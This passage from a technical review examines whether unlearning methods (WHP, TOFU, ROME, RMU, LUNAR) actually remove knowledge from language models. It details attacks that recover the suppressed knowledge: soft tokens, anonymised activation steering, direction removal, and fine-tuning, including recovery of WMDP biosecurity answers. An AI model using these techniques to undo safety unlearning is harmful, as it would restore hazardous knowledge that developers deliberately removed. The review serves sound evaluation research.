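The experimenter uses the correct answer only afterwards, when searching the replies for it. Even picking the best of 3,200 strings supplies at most log₂ 3,200, or 11.6, bits of information.

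The objection that the attacker supplied the answer doesn't apply to soft tokens optimized without it. These attacks still need a control model that was never trained on the information being tested, because the soft token may simply make a model guess more often.

Schwinn and colleagues' test on held-out Harry Potter questions also makes that charge implausible. Tarasov and colleagues found a set of 256 directions that let a small model store about 740 tokens from each of 50 passages, but only about nine tokens per passage when they reused the directions for 50 new ones. A soft token that helps the model answer new questions is therefore probably not storing text.

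*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* applies the capacity argument to the 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to nearly 55%. At two bits per answer, getting 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, just enough to store those answers. But the answers to the few questions used to optimise it contain less than 20 bits.

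The answers could also have come from the original model, which knows much of the material, because the attack rewards prefixes that bring the unlearned model's hidden states closer to the original's. This comparison covers only the examples used in the optimisation, so it seems unlikely to have supplied hundreds of other answers, but the prefix was still not built from the unlearned model alone.

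The paper's own demonstration of injection has a more obvious source of leakage. The experimenters trained a small Llama model on the benchmark until it had memorised the test questions, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven of them. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may contain some of the memorised answers, or it may just have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimising a prefix on a model that hadn't memorised the questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

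The paper recommends that auditors disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, measured by the bits available to the attacker. For an optimised prompt, a more useful measure would be how much information about the answers the optimiser could have seen, since there is more reason to suspect that a single soft token supplied the answers if it was built with them than that a long prompt did if it was built without them.

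*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an audit with the same first author as the random-string experiments, found that answer-free soft tokens do not raise scores on every model. They ought to if they could draw any answer out of any model. On three models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, the attack lowered the overlap with the reference answers, from 0.503 to 0.426 in one case. On the WHP model, it raised the overlap from 0.568 to 0.713, but a plain written instruction to answer accurately did better, at 0.779.

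Schwinn and colleagues reported large gains on TOFU, but they took the best of many replies, whereas these scores come from one reply per question. The new test sets were small, with 16 questions for the two TOFU authors and 35 for Harry Potter. The fall on TOFU shows that an affirmative opening is not enough to produce whatever answer the experimenter is looking for, though it doesn't show that the facts were gone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a never-trained model either, so it is unclear how much of the rise on WHP comes from better guessing.

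### Choosing the control

An untouched base model was enough to expose the problem with putting the answer in the target. It would be too weak a control for an answer-free attack, because it has not learned the usual patterns of TOFU's questions and answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows that learning these patterns matters. Training Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on a few hundred multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors made it significantly more accurate on questions it had not seen. A fairer control is a model trained only on the retain set. Reisizadeh and colleagues used one for repeated sampling, and it could also serve for soft tokens, with the same target, number of steps and number of tries as the unlearned model.

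Image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) could use retrained models as the control in *The Unseen Threat*, which tests unlearned models on slightly altered pictures. They looked for *residual knowledge*, where the unlearned model still recognises an altered picture from the forget set and the retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, over 7% of the forget set showed residual knowledge when the pictures were altered very slightly.

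Even this control needs a baseline. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two models drawn from nearly identical distributions can still have some chance of disagreeing near a given picture. Two retrained models would presumably also disagree on some altered pictures, because training involves chance. The 7% is evidence of memory only to the extent that it exceeds the rate at which two retrained models disagree.

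Retraining a large language model without facts it learned in pretraining, such as the plot of Harry Potter, costs too much for most researchers. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the model and change the subject matter. They use TOFU's invented authors as a subject that none of their ten models has learned, after checking that all ten answer every TOFU question wrongly, and Harry Potter as a subject that all ten have learned. This costs much less, but the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model has learned the answers. Harry Potter's name appears in countless texts, while the invented authors' names may never have appeared in a model's training data. A test that separates the two sets could be responding to the familiarity of the name, which an unlearned model may keep even if it has lost the facts.

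## Steering with anonymised questions: where it works and where it fails

In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) replaced the names in questions about Harry Potter and measured how this changed the WHP model's hidden states. They then enlarged the difference and added it back to the hidden states as the model began its answer. The attack needs no optimiser or target text, so an attacker can build the perturbation without using the right answer. It recovered a good deal about Harry Potter, but failed on TOFU's invented authors and on single facts that ROME had replaced.

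### What the name adds

Activation steering usually starts from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as toxic and non-toxic text. The experimenter subtracts the second set's average hidden state from the first's to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states during generation makes the output more like the first set.

To get a vector for whatever the model associates with the forgotten subject, Seyitoğlu and colleagues used prompts that differ only in the words that point to it. "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" might become "Who is David Miller's best male friend?" They replaced simple first names by hand and used GPT-4 for harder terms such as places and institutions, with 5 to 25 replacements for each term. If a question contained several terms to replace, they used every combination of replacements.

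Let Q be the real question and Q*₁ to Q*_N its anonymised versions. A_l is the hidden state after layer l when the model is about to write the first token of its answer. The steering vector is

S_l(Q) = A_l(Q) − (1/N) · Σ A_l(Q*ₙ)

and steering changes the state from A_l(Q) to A_l(Q) + c · S_l(Q). In the main experiment c was 2 and the layer was the one just before the last. The state for the real question already contains the difference once, so adding it twice more triples it. They steered only the first token of the answer and let the model continue from there by itself.

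To see what steering can and can't recover, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, the scores for "Ron" and "Tom", and the model outputs the name with the higher score.

| | Real question | Anonymised average | Difference | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened memory | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | (6, 3) |
| No memory | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Memory plus a block | (2, 5) | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (6, 9) |

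All three models answer "Tom" before steering. After steering, the model with a weakened memory of Harry's friend answers "Ron". The model with no memory processes Harry's name like any other, so steering has nothing to enlarge and the answer stays "Tom". The model with a block also retains the memory of Ron, but its edit adds 2 to the score for "Tom" whenever Harry's name appears. Steering enlarges every effect of the name, including the block, and the answer stays "Tom". An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell this model from the one with no memory.

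### Picking the answer out of 2,000 replies

Seyitoğlu and colleagues built a set of 62 Harry Potter questions from Schwinn and colleagues' question set, using only questions that the original Llama-2 7B answers easily. They gave the model the start of each answer, so that the next token should be the keyword. They then sampled 2,000 replies of up to ten tokens at a temperature of 2, drawing each token from the 40 most likely. The *correct-answer frequency* is the share of replies that contain the right keyword.

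With Schwinn and colleagues' cumulative success rate, an attacker still has to work out which reply is right. Seyitoğlu and colleagues wanted the right keyword to become the most common one, so that the attacker could pick it. To measure how well this would work, they gave each reply a score equal to the frequency of its most common word, ignoring words like "the". They calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right reply has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance at separating right replies from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

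For instance, suppose the right answer is "Ron". If a model answers "Ron" five times, "Tom" three times and "Sam" twice, every right reply scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUC is 1. If it answers "Ron" three times, "Tom" five times and "Sam" twice, each right reply scores higher than only two of the seven wrong ones, so the AUC drops to 2/7, or about 0.29.

The original model's AUC was 0.98, as expected for questions it could answer. The WHP model scored 0.75 without steering, so the more frequent words in its replies already helped identify the right answers. Steering raised its AUC to 0.92.

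That figure does not mean the attack recovered 92% of the answers. The AUC can also rise without the right answer becoming more frequent. If the model outputs "Ron" three times and seven different wrong names once each, the AUC is 1, although "Ron" is no more common than in the example that scored 0.29. Steering that only spread the wrong answers over more names would therefore look like a success. Here, the right answer did become more frequent on many questions, sometimes by a lot, and slightly less frequent on a few. Seyitoğlu and colleagues do not report how many questions had the right keyword as the most frequent answer, which would be the plainest measure of what an attacker gains.

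Each question had its own steering vector, but the vectors came from the unlearned model's hidden states, so they could not have supplied names the model did not contain.

The steering vectors could still have worked partly by disrupting the model's usual wrong answer, as any disturbance might. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test this, but Seyitoğlu and colleagues report no such control. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports one for a model unlearned with RMU. Random vectors had no effect on the model's accuracy, while removing a direction computed from its own states recovered part of what it had lost.

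### Two failures

For TOFU, the experimenters took a Phi-1.5 model that had learned about the invented authors and made it unlearn two of them. They reduced the 40 reference answers to keywords and allowed 50 tokens per reply. On almost every question, steering lowered the frequency of correct answers or left it unchanged.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested ROME on GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 20 questions about facts such as a person's nationality or mother tongue. ROME had replaced each true answer with a false one. Many of the answers are a single token, so they could compare the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling. Steering made the false answer less likely and spread the probability more evenly over other tokens, but it did not bring back the true answer. For "Tapio Kantanen is a citizen of", the right country was among the 40 most likely tokens.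 They attribute this to the name, which strongly suggests his nationality even without other information about him.

Steering weakened the false answer, which is unexpected. ROME's edit takes effect when the model processes the person's name, and the anonymised questions contain other names. The difference between the hidden states for the original and anonymised questions should therefore include the push toward the false answer, as with the block in the table, and adding it should make that answer more likely. Disrupting the hidden state would flatten the probabilities, and if that is all the vector did, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the true answer was still stored.

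### Many connections, deleted facts or a weak tool

Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the results to how broad the forgotten subject is. A model can link Harry Potter to his best friend through their school, adventures or conversations, and its training data covers them in books, scripts, articles and blog posts. Unlearning has to cut all these connections, and steering toward Harry Potter in general can restore enough of them to reach the answer. A TOFU author's birthplace comes from a simple sentence or two, so steering toward the author has few connections to restore. ROME targets a single fact, which is narrower still.

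The results also fit two other explanations. Unlearning may have deleted the narrow facts, perhaps because there were so few connections to remove. Or the facts may have survived, and steering may be too weak or the wrong method to recover them.

We can't tell from this comparison which of these explanations is right, because the three tests differ in model, unlearning method and kind of answer as well as breadth. WHP may also have been an unusually easy target for this attack. Eldan and Russinovich trained it on text in which ordinary names and terms replaced distinctive ones, so it learned to treat Harry Potter more like anybody else. Anonymised steering roughly reverses this by amplifying whatever still distinguishes Harry Potter from anybody else.

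### The facts that ROME replaced

Other researchers have since tested whether ROME deleted the facts, using the same model and the same dataset of edits, CounterFact. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, relied on the form of the edit. ROME changes one of the model's weight matrices by adding a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts of this kind and orders them by size. In GPT2-XL, the largest part of the edited matrix had almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

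The procedure deleted the largest parts of the edited model. Removing one part made the model return to its original next token in 87% of 310 edits, and removing eleven raised this to about 94%. The procedure used neither the original weights nor any information about the edited facts, so the old answers can only have come from what remained of the edited model.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reached the same conclusion with a single mask that sets 10% of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on others. After editing, GPT2-XL ranked the true answer above the false one in only 0.2% of cases. With the mask, it did so in 82% of unseen cases. The test facts were of the same ten types as the training facts, so the mask may have learned which answers are common. The result from Youssef and colleagues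 doesn't have this problem because they trained nothing.

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME works by writing an exaggerated signal into the hidden states, which later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact. On this account, ROME suppresses the fact, and the subject's name triggers the suppression.

Both methods change weights, so they are not latent-space attacks, but they show that ROME usually leaves the true answer in the model. Deletion therefore can't be the general explanation for why steering failed on ROME edits. The number of connections doesn't explain the failure very well either, since the facts came back as soon as the edit was removed.

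Some of the 20 facts may have been missing from the model before it was edited. Holmov and colleagues found that unedited GPT2-XL gave the true answers in CounterFact an average probability of only 0.045. Seyitoğlu and colleagues selected Harry Potter questions that the original model could answer, but they don't report selecting the ROME facts this way.

### Later versions of the attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose audit also tested soft tokens, tried a method similar to anonymised steering. They added random noise to a name's embedding instead of replacing the name. They averaged the hidden states for several noisy versions, subtracted this average from the state for the real question, and added the difference back during generation. They scored replies by their overlap with a reference answer, and reported both the score for the model's single most likely reply and the average over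 50 sampled replies.

| Unlearned model | Single reply: unsteered → steered | Average of 50: unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| WHP | 0.568 → 0.650 | 0.434 → 0.505 |
| TOFU, two authors, gradient ascent | 0.503 → 0.590 | 0.418 → 0.419 |
| TOFU, two authors, gradient difference | 0.525 → 0.568 | 0.436 → 0.419 |
| TOFU, ten authors, NPO | 0.264 → 0.266 | 0.251 → 0.256 |
| 30 public figures, gradient ascent | 0.274 → 0.538 | 0.214 → 0.252 |

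Results for Harry Potter and TOFU differ again, though the gain on WHP is modest, closing about a fifth of the gap to the original model, which scored 0.973 with single replies. The gains on TOFU with two authors come from only 16 questions and disappear in the averages. They may also be partly due to tuning, since the attack used layer 12, which was the best of six layers on these same models, and it lowered their scores at layer 6.

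The public figures come from RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget real people. In the row shown, Llama-3 8B had unlearned 30 of them, and steering recovered about half of the lost score with single replies but much less on average. When the same model had unlearned them by a method that rewards made-up answers, steering lowered the single-reply score from 0.588 to 0.488. These people appear all over the web, so broad coverage alone can't explain when steering works.

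Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why TOFU resists steering. Developers who use TOFU have the text from which the model learned about the authors, and can train against it directly. Nobody who wants a model to forget Harry Potter or a politician can gather everything the model has read about them. On this account, the result depends on whether unlearning covered the original sources, and TOFU's facts may be closer to being really deleted.

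In 2026, Peleg and colleagues repeated the anonymised attack on three models and three broad subjects. It made correct words more frequent after every unlearning method they tried except gradient ascent, so WHP's peculiar edit does not fully explain the attack's success on Harry Potter. They did not test the attack on narrow facts.

Other forms of steering fail in different places. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared the weights of edited and original models to find the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, then removed those directions from the hidden states. This brought a model unlearned with RMU back to 77% of its original accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The method had the least effect on WHP, which they attribute to deeper edits. Anonymised steering and soft tokens had both already drawn answers out of that model, so a steering method can fail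 on knowledge that is still there. Steering vectors computed separately for each example also had no consistent effect in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which studies leaks of personal information.

### Testing the explanations on TOFU

It is harder to tell whether TOFU's facts survive than it is for ROME, and the answer probably depends on the unlearning method. A model unlearned by gradient difference still beat the never-trained control in Reisizadeh and colleagues' sampling test, so it must have kept some knowledge. Seyitoğlu and colleagues used a different model and do not say which unlearning method they applied, so we can't infer from this result what was left for their attack to find.

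To find out whether steering is too weak, an experimenter could test it on a model that still has the facts. They could leave the weights of a TOFU-trained model unchanged and train a small detachable module that makes it answer "I don't know" to questions about certain authors. Detaching the module would bring the answers back, confirming that the model still had them. If anonymised steering could not recover the answers with the module attached, its failure on properly unlearned models would not show whether the facts had been deleted.

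To test the idea about connections, an experimenter could vary breadth and keep everything else the same. One model could be taught about two invented authors, the first through hundreds of varied stories, interviews and reviews and the second through 20 questions and answers, and then made to unlearn both by the same method. If steering brought back knowledge of only the first author, breadth would be a good explanation, provided that the unlearning had covered all the texts about both. If it had covered only some of the texts about the first author, the result would fit Chen, Zhang and colleagues' explanation just as well.

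## Removing the direction that unlearning added: RMU and LUNAR

Anonymised steering amplifies what a name adds to a model's hidden states. With some unlearning methods, an experimenter can instead look for what the unlearning added and remove it. RMU and LUNAR are the clearest cases because both train a model to shift its hidden states in one chosen direction whenever it processes forget-set text.

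### How RMU shifts the hidden states

Li and colleagues introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, along with the WMDP benchmark. The developer chooses a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which then stays fixed. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = E_F ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_R ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's hidden state after the chosen layer for a text x, and h₀(x) is the corresponding state in a frozen copy of the original model. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The forget-set part is zero when every state equals c·u, a vector of length c in the random direction, and the retain-set part is zero when every state equals h₀(x).

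In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), Dang, Pham and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They applied RMU at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, so moving a retain-set state added 1,200 times as much to the loss as missing the forget-set target by the same distance. Training changed weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7, so the 24 later layers kept their original weights and any facts stored in them.

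When c was 5 or 10, the forget-set states pointed almost exactly along u. Dang and colleagues describe such a state as c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. The later layers then receive nearly the same input whatever the question, and the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. The target has to be long compared with the original state. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at later ones, where the states were already longer than 6.5. A variant that made the target five times as long as the original state worked at most layers.

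The shift also has to keep the same direction throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of RMU that adds c·u to the original state instead of replacing the state with c·u. With one fixed vector, average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new random vector at every training step, the pushes cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 53.1%. A developer can't disguise the shift by changing its direction during training, because the method stops working.

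### Finding the shift and deleting it

To estimate the shift, an experimenter can run the same forget-set questions through the unlearned model and the original, average each model's hidden states at a given layer, and subtract the original's average from the unlearned model's. This *difference of means* gives a vector r. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, and direction removal deletes the part of a state h that lies along it:

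h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The dot product h · r̂ measures how far the state extends along r̂. The formula therefore removes the whole shift even if unlearning pushed some questions' states further than others.

Suppose a state consists of three numbers, and the answer is A if the third is positive and B if it is negative.

| | Original model | After unlearning | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
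| Question 1 (answer A) | (0, 0, 2) | (6, 8, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Question 2 (answer B) | (0, 0, −2) | (6, 8, −0.5) | (0, 0, −0.5) |

The average state is (0, 0, 0) in the original model and (6, 8, 0) after unlearning. The difference r is therefore (6, 8, 0), with length 10, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). For question 1, h · r̂ is 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10, and subtracting 10 r̂ from h leaves (0, 0, 0.5).

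The third number kept the right sign throughout, but unlearning made it hard to use. In models like Zephyr, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so a large shift makes the rest of the state relatively small. If we rescale the states for question 1 to length 1, the third number is 1 in the original model, 0.05 after unlearning, and 1 again after removal. The direction has a zero in the position that determines the answer, as in the earlier two-question example, because the traces of A and B cancelled in the average.

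If training had driven the third number to exactly zero, where RMU's forget-set loss is lowest, removing the shift would leave (0, 0, 0) for both questions and neither answer would come back. Dang and colleagues (2025) treated ε as random noise. If that were literally true, removing the shift would leave only noise. The loss doesn't determine what ε contains, so this has to be tested by removing the shift.

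### What came back on WMDP

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this with three edited versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU version. They made the second with NPO, adding a loss term to protect the knowledge they wanted to keep. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method, to train the third to decline the questions, without trying to remove any knowledge.

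They computed the directions from questions that a GPT-4 model wrote from forget-set documents, not from the benchmark's questions. They removed one direction at each layer while the unlearned model answered WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, and took the most probable of the four letters as its answer. The table shows the accuracy on the WMDP questions.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
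| After editing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction removal, using the original model | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Direction removal, using only the edited model | 54.6% | 49.4% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Removing the direction restored all the accuracy that the RMU model had lost. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed (57.1% before removal and 57.3% after), so removal had not simply made the model better at multiple-choice questions. The logit lens, which reads hidden states without changing them, had reached at most 31.8% accuracy at any layer of the same model, so an auditor who relied on it would have thought the knowledge was gone.

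Removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 was enough for a full recovery, and removing only the one at layer 7 gave 56.7%. The later layers receive information about a question only through the states after layer 7, so what Dang and colleagues call the error in those states must still have contained a good deal of information. It need not have included the answers, because the later layers still had their original weights and could supply the fact if the information was enough to identify the question.

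Removing directions recovered less knowledge from the NPO model, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. The evidence for this is weak. NPO's loss acts on the output, so there is no particular reason for it to shift all the hidden states in one direction, and a method that relies on such a shift may miss knowledge that is still there. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples restored full accuracy for all three models, including NPO. Removing directions also damaged the NPO model, lowering its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. In the tests on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, removing directions at every layer lowered NPO's MMLU score to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. The best result on those questions came from removing a direction at layer 15 alone, which raised accuracy from 32.7% to 35.0%.

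The fourth row of the table covers the case where an experimenter has only the edited model. Łucki and colleagues subtracted the model's average state on ordinary text from its average state on forget-set questions. They tried Wikipedia articles and MMLU questions as the ordinary text, and the table gives the better result for each model. The difference between the two averages contains the shift that unlearning added, but also whatever normally distinguishes hazardous biology from other subjects, and deleting that could remove something the model needs. That may be why RMU recovered only to 54.6%. NPO recovered more with this method than with the one that uses the original model. So did DPO in the table, although the paper's appendix gives 56.1% for DPO with either method.

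### Ten examples of other biology

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it is another way to check whether the knowledge survived unlearning. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. Ten texts chosen to exclude the forgotten topics can't have taught it that many answers, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model already.

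These examples are somewhat related to the test subject, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated. WMDP's biology retain set consists of general biology papers, chosen to exclude the topics in the test. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on relatives of RMU, biology papers of this kind restored the knowledge but Wikipedia articles did not. However, a 2026 forum post reports that training on school maths problems raised an RMU version of Llama-3 8B from 28.1% to 69.5% on the biology questions, close to the original's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. How closely the training text must resemble the forgotten subject is still unclear. The maths result is better evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, because school maths problems don't teach biology.

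### Why the direction is better evidence than a soft token

Direction removal gives the experimenter much less freedom than Chen and colleagues' soft tokens, which an optimiser fitted to one answer at a time. It uses the same direction for every question, and that direction comes from an average rather than a search for the right answers. Removal also can't restore a distinction that the model has lost, because it only deletes part of each hidden state. If unlearning had made the hidden states for two questions identical, they would still be identical after removal.

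The best RMU result remains in some doubt because the directions themselves may contain information about the subject. A direction for each layer adds up to over 130,000 numbers, enough to hold such information, and the original model, which knows the subject, was used to compute them. *Beyond forgetting* tests this well, using models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. The experimenters computed directions from cybersecurity questions alone, then removed them while the models answered biology questions. In the table, "add" means that unlearning pushed the hidden states toward the vector named. "Reverse" is a different method, which strongly reverses the part of the state that lies along the vector. The original model scored 63.9%.

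| Unlearning method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After removing directions from biology questions | After removing directions from cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector | 26.8% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| Add a "truthfulness" vector | 29.7% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Add a "positive sentiment" vector | 26.5% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Reverse "truthfulness" | 39.8% | 54.4% | 59.3% |
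| Reverse "positive sentiment" | 38.8% | 50.7% | 34.2% |

In the first three rows, removing directions from cybersecurity questions restored biology knowledge just as well as removing directions from biology questions. The cybersecurity directions seem unlikely to have contained the answers to a thousand biology questions. A simpler explanation is that unlearning added the same direction for both subjects, and removing it made the knowledge of both accessible again.

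The two reversing methods were harder to undo, perhaps because their shifts are less consistent. They train the state h toward h − c(h · λ)λ, where λ is the vector. Setting c to 1 would delete the component along λ, but c was 50 in one of these models and 120 in the other. With c at 50, a component of 0.5 becomes −24.5 and one of −0.5 becomes 24.5. If a forget set contains both kinds of question, their shifts partly cancel in the average, so the difference of means estimates the direction poorly. For the model in the last row, removing the directions from cybersecurity questions also cut the MMLU score from 49.5% to 36.9%, so the drop in biology reflects general damage.

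Recovery also depends on which direction is removed. In the forum post with the maths problems, removing random directions from six unlearned versions of Llama-3 8B brought no significant recovery, as in *Representational Inertia*.

### Models with no clean direction

In those six models, difference-of-means directions worked best where one would expect a consistent shift, except in the NPO model. The RMU version rose from 28.0% to 53.9% on the biology questions, and a variant of RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%. The NPO model rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the subject, so it is unclear what its choice of letters means. A model trained to answer "I don't know" rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%. For gradient difference and a variant of NPO, the author tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method each and found no confirmed recovery.

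The author also tested whether unlearning works through a model's general tendency to refuse some requests. In five of the six models, the author either found no clean direction for refusal or couldn't tell because the model was too damaged. The author did find one in the variant of RMU, and deleting it didn't change accuracy on the biology questions. In that model at least, the shift that hides the knowledge is separate from the tendency to refuse.

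A model can choose the right letter without understanding the question, so the author had the models write explanations for a small sample of questions that direction removal had turned from wrong to right. The explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for its variant. On questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63% and 60%, so much of the bad reasoning was there before removal. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstates how much usable knowledge came back, though by less than the 40% alone suggests.

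### LUNAR and the contract it cannot discuss

RMU leaves a model writing nonsense about forgotten subjects. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) aimed instead for a model that would say it couldn't answer. They tested their method on PISTOL, a benchmark of contracts between invented companies, after first training the model on those contracts. After unlearning, the model was asked for the effective date of a contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, which is 06-02-1998, and replied that it could not determine the date.

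A model trained without that contract answered 05-09-2002. Unlearning is usually judged by how closely the result matches such a model, so a confident wrong guess would be correct behavior, but Shen and colleagues count it as a hallucination. On their combined measure of forgetting and retention, where lower is better, LUNAR scores 7.8 and retraining scores 34.1. The measure must therefore depend on something other than how closely a model resembles one that never learned the facts.

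LUNAR starts by averaging the activations in one layer on two sets of prompts. The reference prompts are ones that the original model already declines or says it can't answer, such as questions about imaginary countries. The other set is the forget set. Subtracting the forget-set average from the reference average gives the *unlearning vector*, r. *TULIP* (2026) writes the loss as

L = E_F ‖a(x) − a₀(x) − c·r‖ + E_R ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖

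The activation a(x) is the output of the layer's MLP, which processes each token's vector separately, and a₀(x) is its value in the original model. The coefficient c sets how much of r is added. Shen and colleagues use c = 1.

RMU's target is the same vector for every forget-set text, so a perfect RMU edit would erase the differences between questions at that layer. LUNAR's target is the original activation plus a fixed vector, c·r. If training reached that target exactly, every difference between questions would survive and subtracting c·r would restore the original activations, so the edit would only suppress the knowledge.

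LUNAR trains only the down-projection, the last matrix in the MLP. When it edits one layer, everything before that matrix computes the same hidden states as in the original model, so LUNAR doesn't delete the information in the strict sense. An experiment is needed only to find out whether anyone can get the information past the edited layer.

### An attack that failed

Shen and colleagues reported that an attacker could not easily recover unlearned knowledge by removing the direction that unlearning added. They edited three layers instead of one, gave the attacker the exact unlearning vectors, and subtracted each vector from the activations at its layer. After the subtraction, the replies' ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, fell from 0.007 to 0.000 for Llama-2 7B and from 0.060 to 0.000 for Gemma-7B. It rose only for Qwen2-7B, from 0.012 to 0.160.

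Other attacks did little better. Skipping the edited layers gave scores between 0.115 and 0.150, and Shen and colleagues attributed the increase to stray matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Rounding the weights to four bits, which undoes some unlearning methods, gave at most 0.167, and rephrasing the questions gave at most 0.036.

They suggest that subtraction fails because training never quite reaches its target. Many different activations lead a model to say that it can't answer, but giving a specific date requires a precise activation, so a small error is enough to spoil the answer. That is plausible, but projection would avoid this problem, which comes from subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose the edit moves the activation for one question by 0.7r and for another by 1.2r. Subtracting r leaves errors of −0.3r and 0.2r. Projection removes each activation's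 entire component along r, so neither error remains.

### Why the edit is nearly rank one

ROME's edits have rank one, meaning that all the rows of the added matrix are multiples of a single row. LUNAR's come out nearly the same way, and the algebra shows why. To prove that training converges, Shen and colleagues treat it as a least-squares problem. Let each row of H be the input to the down-projection for one token, and let W₀ be the original matrix. The target output is HW₀ + s rᵀ, where s is a column with a 1 for each forget-set token and a 0 for each retain-set token. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the solution is

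W = W₀ + w rᵀ, where w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀs

The added matrix w rᵀ has rank one, since every row is a multiple of r. For example, if w were (1, 2) and r were (3, 1), the rows would be (3, 1) and (6, 2). For an input h, the edited matrix gives the original output, hW₀, plus (h · w) times r. Because h · w is close to 1 for forget-set tokens and close to 0 for others, the edit adds roughly r to the output for forget-set tokens and almost nothing for others. It changes the output only along r. Real training takes small steps and uses a slightly different loss, so its edit should be close to rank one but not exactly so.

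### The July 2026 test

A forum post from July 2026 tested this. Its author applied LUNAR to Llama-2 7B at layer 22 only, to make it forget a set of PISTOL contracts. Afterwards the model answered about 5% of the questions correctly on the first try. The author then compared the original and edited weights, found that the difference was nearly rank one, and removed its main direction from the MLP's output. First-try accuracy rose to 100%.

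Guessing could not have produced that score, because nobody can guess the dates of contracts between invented companies. Finding the direction required the original weights, but a single direction used for all the questions could hardly have supplied each contract's details. The answers must still have been reaching layer 22, with the direction that unlearning added keeping later layers from using them.

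The author also tried to find the direction from the edited model's behaviour alone. At each of the 32 layers, the author took the average activation on forget-set prompts that the model declined and subtracted the average on prompts that it answered. The difference was much larger at layer 22 than at any other layer, which showed that the edit was there. The direction found at that layer had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one found from the weights.

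Removing it raised accuracy to 0.45, well short of 1.00 even though the two directions were almost the same. The best setting deleted only half of the activation's extent along the direction, which would leave roughly half of the push in place. Deleting more garbled the text, and deleting less left the answers fluent but wrong. The post doesn't explain why full removal worked with one direction and not the other. Choosing the best setting also required the right answers, which an outside attacker would not have.

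The author also recovered answers with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that overlapped with the correct ones. After five passes through the questions, first-try accuracy was 0.60. This is weaker evidence than direction removal, because each reward gave the model some information about the answer. Still, before this training, the edited model answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 tries, so there were some correct answers to reward from the start.

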